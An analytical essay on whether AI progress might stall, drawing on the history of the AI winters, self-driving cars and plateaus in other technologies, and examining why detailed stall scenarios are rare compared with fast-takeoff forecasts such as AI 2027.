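Popular histories describe two AI winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began in the late 1980s. In *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, Sparks (2024) applied the pattern to the November 2024 reports about scaling and warned of a third winter. In his account, disappointment leads to budget cuts, the cuts slow research, and slower research causes more disappointment. The historical record supports the claim that disappointment leads to budget cuts much better than the claim that the cuts slow research.

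Accounts of the first AI winter usually begin with James Lighthill, a British mathematician from outside the field who spent two months surveying it. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from other scientists. Lighthill saw respectable progress in automating particular tasks and in modelling the nervous system by computer, but found work on general-purpose robots, which was supposed to connect the two, even more disappointing than the rest. British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

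McCarthy writes in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the survey was meant to help Britain's Science Research Council decide which requests for AI funding to support. The historian Thomas Haigh says in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023) that the Council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing funds from one laboratory, at Edinburgh. In the United States, AI lost funding because Congress, worried about military influence over universities, barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), in 1973 from paying for work without a direct military use.

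Haigh also shows that the field grew during what were supposedly its worst years. The main American association for AI researchers and enthusiasts had 1,241 members in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership doesn't measure capability, but it shows that cuts at a few famous laboratories did not drive most people out of the field.

AI did have a technical problem before the funding cuts. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted that machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". The programs of the time searched through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 sequences. More money would have bought faster computers, but a computer ten times as fast could look only one step further ahead.

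### Expert systems and the second winter

In the 1980s, companies turned to expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with human specialists. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) describes the best-known one, XCON, which configured orders for the computer maker DEC. It started with 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and some sold expensive computers built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. In 1983 DARPA began a large programme that included a self-driving military vehicle.

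At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, described a "worst case scenario" in which DARPA's vehicle failed, every start-up closed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the word AI. He called this unlikely, but most of it happened. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987. General-purpose workstations could do the Lisp machines' work for a fraction of the price, as Sparks recounts, and the market for specialised hardware collapsed.

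The hardware failed because better-value alternatives replaced it, so its collapse is weak evidence about what AI could do. The software had a deeper fault, because companies that bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its systems, and few other companies could afford that. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which also began as a bold academic idea sold by start-ups. Customers could run the databases without an in-house research group, and nearly every large company came to use them.

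This time interest did fall. In *Between the Booms* (2024), Haigh reports that attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s. Grants became harder to get, which meant fewer opportunities for doctoral students.

Capability kept rising nonetheless. In 1984 IBM could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, an ordinary home computer could transcribe continuous speech well enough to be useful. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train neural networks with several layers, with a method developers still use. Ten years later, banks were using neural networks to read the numbers on cheques. Researchers often avoided calling this work AI, so anyone who tracked the field by its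 name would have missed much of the progress.

Experts in the boom years also misjudged which methods would succeed. Modern language models begin as random neural networks, but a leading 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences because no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had met "with any degree of success".

The second winter was therefore a collapse in funding and reputation, together with the failure of one method. Several of today's most important methods come from those years, so the period doesn't support the OECD's use of winters as a precedent for new algorithms failing to appear. It suggests that the successor to a stalled method may already exist in an unfashionable area of research. The lost grants may well have delayed today's methods, but nobody can say by how much.

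### Self-driving cars

Driverless vehicles had a second boom after several cars completed a 60-mile course through mock city streets in a 2007 DARPA competition. Companies promised that the public would have them within a few years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020, but there were none by then. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024.

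Meanwhile Waymo, Google's sister company, grew from about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 by April 2025. Part of that growth came from buying more cars and entering new cities, so it doesn't directly measure how much better the cars drove. But it does show that the technology had not stalled for good when expectations collapsed.

The long wait makes sense if people won't use a driverless car until it is extremely reliable. Suppose a car fails on one trip in 100, the public will accept one failure in a million, and engineers halve the failure rate every year. They would need about 13 years of steady progress, and customers would see nothing until a sudden success at the end. AI agents could follow the same path in jobs where mistakes have serious consequences, and a string of failed products would then look like a plateau even though the agents were steadily improving.

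### Why a plateau is hard to see coming

Many technologies grow roughly exponentially at first and then level off. The simplest description is logistic growth,

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

where x is the level of performance, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the very beginning. Dividing by x gives the growth rate at any later moment, r(1 − x/K). When performance is a tenth of the way to the ceiling, this is still 90% of its first value.

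AI's time horizon reached 16 hours in spring 2026. Suppose it has a ceiling of 160 hours, and that it doubled every four months when it was far below that ceiling.

| Time horizon | Share of ceiling | Growth rate compared with the start | Current doubling time | Time since 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 10% | 90% | 4.4 months | 0 |
| 40 hours | 25% | 75% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 80 hours | 50% | 50% | 8 months | 13 months |
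| 144 hours | 90% | 10% | 40 months | 25 months |

Progress slows from nearly full speed to almost nothing in about two years. If the ceiling were 1,600 hours instead, the doubling time at 16 hours would be 4.0 months rather than 4.4. METR's estimates for the best models are far too uncertain to distinguish between the two ceilings. A steady trend is therefore good evidence about the next few months but weak evidence about whether a ceiling lies a few doublings away.

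Airliner speeds also levelled off with little warning. By the IPCC's figures, cruising speed grew about 5.6% a year as it rose from 100 to 300 knots. It still grew about 4% a year over roughly the next decade, as jets arrived, but then growth almost stopped.

The logistic curve also leaves out what happens when a new method replaces the old one. An engineer in 1945 could reasonably have predicted that aircraft speeds would level off, because propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. The jet engine would have proved him wrong. An engineer in 1965 who expected supersonic airliners to provide the next rise in speed would also have been wrong. AI developers have already made one such switch, from scaling up pretraining to training models to reason, but the history of aviation gives no rule for predicting whether another will come in time to prevent a stall.

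### Which causes have a counterpart in AI

Nobody has found an equivalent of the speed of sound for AI, a level of ability at which further progress suddenly becomes much harder. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics evidently allows human-level intelligence at very low power. Developers still face physical limits, however. Hobbs and colleagues report that a training run in 2030 might need about 6 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 20 that all American data centres together use, and that power could start to limit growth at about that time. Unlike the speed of sound, this limit would ease with more efficient chips or algorithms.

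Cost is the closest parallel. The price of the compute for a leading training run rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024, a rate that would take it from $100 million to $17 billion in five years. As with Concorde, the next model might be possible but not worth building. Some customers may already have models good enough for them. GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a demanding school mathematics competition, compared with 42% for GPT-4o, yet users comparing answers did not prefer it. Some of the experts the OECD consulted pointed out that many people have no use for that kind of skill. But the comparison with Concorde weakens if better AI can do whole jobs that today's can't, because an AI that could replace a research team would be worth far more to its buyer than the few hours saved by a supersonic flight.

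AI developers have used most of the good public text, and they may have found the easiest improvements to algorithms, much as microbiologists found the easiest antibiotics first. Using AI can also spoil the supply of text, somewhat as using antibiotics breeds resistance, because the web is filling up with AI-written text that may be worse for training. Unlike microbiologists searching soil for new drugs, AI developers can generate some of the data they need, at least in subjects where a computer can check the answers. Depletion is therefore more likely to cause uneven progress than a general halt.

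Funding is the hardest to compare. Haigh attributes early AI's dependence on a few government agencies to three weaknesses: a handful of laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and they had no products with clear commercial potential. The first two are true again today, but AI companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year from customers. Those sales would probably keep some research going through a crash. However, far more money is at stake now, and the companies' current revenue doesn't cover all their spending on data centres.

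We also can't estimate how likely a stall is from these histories, because people chose them for having stalled. Haigh notes that computer graphics, databases and communication by computer eventually surpassed the optimistic forecasts of the 1960s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for about 50 years. A fair estimate would need a list of technologies chosen without knowing how each one turned out, and none of the scenarios uses such a list.

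### When the technology helps to improve itself

The most important difference is that AI helps with AI research, whereas a faster airliner doesn't help anyone design the next one and a new antibiotic doesn't help anyone discover others. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that generates many candidate algorithms, tests them automatically and builds on the best. It has improved several algorithms used in AI systems.

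AI help with research would prevent a plateau only if it raised K, the ceiling in the logistic formula, by finding methods that the present approach lacks. AI that only makes researchers faster raises r, the growth rate. If r doubled, the time horizon in the example would go from 16 hours to 144 in about 13 months instead of 25, and would then level off at the same ceiling.

Computer chips are a partial precedent for AI that helps improve itself. Chip designers have long used computers to design better computers, whereas Boeing's engineers drew the 747's more than 75,000 technical drawings by hand. That feedback helped chip designers fit ever more transistors on a chip, but processor speeds still stalled when the heat became too great. Designers got round the limit by using more processors together instead of making each one faster. Human designers came up with that change, and an AI that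 could propose and test such changes itself would be unlike any of the technologies that stalled before.

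## Why detailed stall scenarios are rare

Hardly anyone has written a long scenario in which AI progress stalls, although the history of stalled technologies offers plenty of material for one. Short descriptions of a stall are fairly common, but long narratives with dates and figures, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), are nearly always about AI that keeps getting better.

### Counting the scenarios

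The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sketched five possible futures in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023). In one, "AI-Fizzle", AI progress soon stalls. AI raises productivity and replaces some workers, but most of its promise goes unfulfilled for decades, as nuclear power's did. The cause might be political, or the data and computing power required might rise so steeply with reliability that people remain the better choice for most jobs. "AI-Fizzle" takes up about 240 of the roughly 1,120 words on the five worlds, or 21%, almost exactly an equal share. None of the five descriptions includes dates.

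The table also includes the scenario sets from the British government, the OECD and the Centre for Future Generations. It counts only futures in which progress slows or stalls without anyone intending it.

| Source | Futures | Progress slows | Progress stalls | Form of the stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson and Barak | 5 | 0 | 1 | Two paragraphs, no dates |
| Government Office for Science, first edition | 5 | 1 | 0 | None |
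| Government Office for Science, second edition | 5 | 2 | 0 | None |
| Hobbs and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 1 | A picture of AI in 2030 |
| Centre for Future Generations | 5 | 0 | 1 | A story from 2025 to 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | 2 endings | 0 | 0 | None |

Progress slows in four of the 24 futures in the first five rows and stalls in three. Scenario sets do include stalls, then, partly because people who choose futures for variety usually want a slow one. But of the 24, only "Plateau" follows a stall from year to year, and progress resumes in one of its two endings. "A Bright Winter" is therefore the only dated account of a lasting stall in the table.

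*AI 2027* is far more detailed than most of the scenario sets. By the end of 2026, its fictional company OpenBrain earns $35 billion a year and the world's AI draws 38 gigawatts of power. From January 2027, the entries cover single months. It has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, but the slowdown is deliberate and temporary, and AI still becomes superhuman.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, offers $2,500 on its *About Us* page for a high-quality alternative scenario, and offers to bet with anyone who disagrees with a forecast. One of its three examples of work that would have qualified is titled *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. Some replies were gloomier than the original. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, which has long warned about superintelligence, explores other paths but treats the "race" ending, in which humanity is wiped out, as the only realistic one.

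### "A Medium Scenario"

Three independent writers answered the call in June 2025 with "A Medium Scenario". They use "medium" for futures in which AI has large effects without becoming superintelligent. Their story begins with GPT-5 and the claim that the quick gains from training models to reason are nearly used up. It also includes a 32% tariff on graphics chips, which raises the total cost of a data centre by about 13% if, as the writers assume, the chips make up 41% of that cost.

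Agents become roughly as reliable as people in the summer of 2026. In spring 2027 companies start selling a "drop-in worker" good enough for most office jobs, and by that summer firms have almost stopped hiring people for these jobs. Reported unemployment reaches 6% in the winter of 2026–27, 10% a year later and 25% by the end of 2029. The American government sends cheques and then introduces a basic income of $1,000 a month. By the end of 2028 humanoid robots can do nearly anything a person can do, and in 2029 the economy grows at 20% a year. People spend most of their free time on a social network full of AI-generated videos and companions, and by 2035 they have almost stopped having children.

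In this scenario, the ability to solve hard, unfamiliar problems levels off. The scenario treats this ability as separate from reliability and from the length of task an agent can manage. The best models of 2027 reason better than about 96% of people, but improving on that takes so much inference compute that humans still do most AI research, and no runaway improvement follows.

In this scenario, AI falls short of superintelligence, and only one ability, reasoning, plateaus. It plateaus far above its mid-2025 level, while everything else keeps improving for years. By 2029 machines can do almost every job, so a ministry would learn little from the scenario about whether its plans would survive a stall.

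Some of the near-term forecasts were good. The writers expected a model released in November 2025 to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, and a reader pointed out that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 45%. They also forecast faster change in the labour market than has occurred. In the story, hiring for office work falls by more than two thirds by autumn 2026. The measured shortfall in employment among young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% in June, although hiring can fall much faster than employment.

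Their main argument for a limit short of superintelligence is that we see no other civilisations. They reason that if civilisations usually developed superintelligence, one would have spread visibly through the galaxy by now. But the lack of visible civilisations is weak evidence about what computers can do, because it could also mean that life hardly ever begins. One of the writers, replying to readers, called the limit plausible but far from certain.

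### "Slopworld 2035"

"Slopworld 2035" describes a disaster caused by AI that is dumber than people. A corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm and replaces 99% of its architects with a chatbot. The chatbot only fills in a form, which an ordinary program turns into a building. Underpaid workers in India take over whenever a customer becomes frustrated, and the one remaining architect hurriedly replaces the materials in each design with the cheapest ones that look similar. A developer orders an apartment block and gets one with black mould, rooms too narrow to use and no boiler room. He still makes more money than he would have with real architects, because the design was so cheap and it is the tenants who suffer from the faults.

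Other industries follow. AI companies run a campaign against experts who object, universities lose their funding, and airports lay off 90% of their air traffic controllers. Finally, an official connects an AI early-warning system to the nuclear arsenal, and the system misidentifies a cloud of escaped balloons as incoming missiles.

Of the two independent stories, this one is closer to a stall. Its models get better at coding and exams, but this doesn't help them much elsewhere, and their progress is incremental or absent in fields without plentiful data. Capabilities aren't quite frozen, since the writer thinks the AI would have to be somewhat better than that of early 2025. The story gives almost no dates outside its title, while the other story has dates but no general stall.

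In "Slopworld 2035", Vastum's investors have paid for machines that replace workers. When the machines don't improve enough, the company replaces the workers anyway and hides the failures, a possibility the official scenarios mostly leave out. In "Plateau", by contrast, disappointed investors leave and developers turn to making useful products. Both responses to a stall are plausible. Which one prevails would depend on whether buyers can recognise bad work and whether they bear its costs, which they don't in the apartment block example.

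The writer considers the whole chain of events very unlikely. Much of the public already distrusts AI and would demand regulation long before the end, so the scenario requires a small group of rich people powerful enough to ignore them. The writer still finds it more plausible than the usual stories of superintelligent takeover, because it depends on less advanced technology. It could also happen with well-meaning AI, since a system can do a job badly without having bad goals.

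### Forecasters who expect speed

The most obvious explanation is that the people who write dated scenarios expect fast progress. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project says it expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Its stated goal in *AI 2027* was to predict accurately, and it built the story around the year it then thought most likely. Forecasters who expect fast progress and write only their most likely scenario will leave out a stall, even if they give it a 30% chance.

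The AI Futures Project's methods also make it hard to explore a stall. The group runs a tabletop exercise in which players act out the arrival of advanced AI. It says the game starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when a company has just built a superhuman coder, and that most games end in superintelligence. The exercise therefore doesn't cover what happens if no one builds a superhuman coder.

*AI 2027* does allow for diminishing returns, but mostly after AI has taken over the research. Suppose human researchers would have run into hard limits after five to ten years. AI that made progress 100 times as fast would run into the same limits after

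(5 to 10 years) / 100 ≈ 18 to 37 days

In this account a plateau does come, but AI has already improved enormously by the time it arrives.

These forecasters give slow futures a substantial chance, so disbelief can't fully explain why they rarely describe them in detail. In August 2026, Halstead's forecast left a 20% chance that AI able to replace a company's programmers would not exist by January 2035. Neither of the group's two main scenarios describes that future. In the second, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), superintelligence is delayed until 2040, but by a verified deal between the United States and China. Even with this delay, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. They add that Kokotajlo offers the scenario as a proposal, not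 a prediction.

Outsiders have had some influence in the other direction. Gary Marcus reviewed *AI 2027*. MATS's recruitment notice, *AI Futures Project*, invites people to write scenarios that branch off the group's own or explore "other important worlds", so the group's members evidently see that some are missing.

### Sceptics who decline to write one

People who doubt the fast forecasts have mostly argued against them without offering a rival scenario. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, observed that most of the scenario's critics focused on whether progress would be that fast. A critic can show that a forecast is too fast without describing what 2030 would look like instead.

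Narayanan and Kapoor refuse on principle to write detailed scenarios. In AI as Normal Technology, they recount that the AI 2027 team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045 and regards the lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such forecasting only makes sense to someone who already shares the AI 2027 team's view of AI. They think the technology doesn't determine a timetable, because people and institutions can still choose between very different futures.

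Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A stall scenario could be built from claims like these about where particular abilities will level off. But Narayanan and Kapoor are not the obvious people to write one, because their argument does not depend on models ceasing to improve. They thought it strange that they had gained new readers because people were disappointed with GPT-5.

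Specific forecasts also expose forecasters to ridicule. Jasmine Sun, who interviewed Kokotajlo, expected people to make fun of the AI 2027 team for whatever it got wrong. An essayist who writes that progress will be slower than people think runs less risk, because no single month can prove the essay wrong. Forecasters of rapid progress have the same incentive to be vague, but some publish dates anyway. A sceptic who did so would attract less interest, because few readers would look forward to checking a forecast of little change.

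Until recently, the two sides also disagreed less about the near future than their reputations suggest. At a workshop in July 2025, some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. The workshop led to a joint statement that November by Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world would probably still look basically the same early that year. They also agreed that systems might beat experts on every current benchmark yet sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, respectively, for AI that can do virtually everything people can.

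A stall scenario ending in 2028 would have added little, because both camps already agreed on what the years until then would look like. That is less true now, because by November 2026 Lifland's group thought AI that could replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Even a stall scenario covering only the next two years would therefore differ from what the group expects.

### Few events, or events that are hard to date

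Detailed stall scenarios may be rare because a stall makes a dull story. "A Medium Scenario" offers some support for this. It has fifteen entries for the four and a half years to the end of 2029, while AI is transforming the economy, but once AI and society have settled down, it skips straight to 2035.

The stall in "Plateau" includes a failed training run, a share crash and the closure of many start-ups. A real stall would also bring elections, lawsuits, strikes and changes in how firms work, but it is hard to predict when such events would happen. Someone forecasting rapid progress can extend lines on a graph for compute and test scores, as "AI 2027" did for 2025 and 2026. In a stall those lines are flat, so the forecaster has to predict how people will use the technology.

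Forecasters are bad at predicting how society and institutions will respond to technology. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), is an example. *AI as Normal Technology* calls its technical predictions eerily accurate but says its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate how unpredictable institutions can be with American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious. A forecaster in 1990 could easily have predicted better equipment, but not that nobody would install it for decades.

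### Ceilings that go out of date

A stall scenario has to state a level at which AI stops improving, and models will eventually pass that level if they keep improving. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a ceiling at twice the current level lasts four months. Models quickly passed the ceiling in the OECD paper, and most of those four months had gone by between its evidence cut-off and its publication.

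A stall scenario with a higher ceiling stays plausible for longer, but it no longer describes a stall near today's level. If the horizon doubles every four months, a ceiling that holds for two years has to be 2⁶, or 64, times the starting level. From a horizon of 16 hours, that gives 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. AI that could complete six-month projects would be very different from today's. The British government's scenarios have the same drawback. Their second edition raised the floor, so they will stay believable for longer but no longer cover a stall at the present level.

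This reason best explains why the existing stall scenarios have dated so badly. It is a weaker reason not to write one, because an author can describe the ceiling relative to what the best systems can do when progress stops, and update a single figure each year.

### Whether the shortage is reasonable

Planners have some good reasons to spend more time on fast futures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stall has a 30% chance of happening and a very fast takeoff has a 10% chance. If being unprepared would do a country 10 units of harm in a stall and 1,000 in a takeoff, the expected harm is 3 units from the stall and 100 from the takeoff. Aaronson and Barak make a similar judgement when they call regulation "not terribly important" in "AI-Fizzle".

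A stalled world is also easier to study without a detailed scenario, because economists can already survey firms about the models they have. They can't do this for superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. And many of the problems of a stall would develop slowly enough for governments to respond after it had begun. In *AI 2027*, that would be too late, because AI goes from doing most of an engineer's job to surpassing people at everything within a single year.

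Comparing the expected losses in the two futures doesn't settle which one most needs another scenario, though. Planners will probably learn less from the tenth detailed account of a fast takeoff than from the first good account of a lasting stall. Some of the damage in a stall could also be sudden. Pension funds, power companies and local governments are making commitments that depend on demand for AI continuing to grow, and a market crash could come before they have a plan for it.

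Having detailed scenarios of fast progress but few of a stall can also distort judgement. Each added event makes a story less likely to be entirely right. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each 90% likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Yet readers tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a bare statement. "Slopworld 2035" warns that readers of fiction suspend disbelief and that a story has no good way to express uncertainty. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including Vice President Vance. No account of a stall has had an audience close to that size, so officials thinking about the future of AI are likely to picture fast progress, whatever probability they would give it.

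Lastly, the shortage of detailed stall scenarios makes sceptics harder to judge. The AI Futures Project defends giving dates by arguing that people can later check who was right. This works best if both sides make dated predictions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred, but there are hardly any sceptical timelines to compare it with.

The small number of stall scenarios is defensible, but at least one should be thorough and current, and none is. Two or three would be enough if they were kept up to date.

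### What a good stall scenario would specify

Each of the existing accounts leaves out something that a planner would need. A better one would state:

- Which abilities stop improving, on which measure and at what level. "A Medium Scenario" is useful here because it separates reasoning from reliability. The level should be relative to the best systems on the day the stall begins.
- The cause, and preferably a single one, because it affects which companies gain and how long the stall lasts.
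- What continues to improve. Prices could fall, robots could get better, and firms could learn to use the same models well, with very different results for employment.
- Who realises that progress has stopped, and when. Developers would probably know months before investors, and investors before the public. The harm in "Slopworld 2035" depends on that gap never closing.
- How long the stall lasts and what ends it, including what people outside the AI companies would notice first.
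- Dated figures that could turn out wrong, such as the share of firms using agents, the price of a fixed level of ability, the revenue of the largest developers and the number of people working on AI safety.
- A probability, even if it is only a rough range such as 5% to 15% for a stall of at least five years beginning before 2030.
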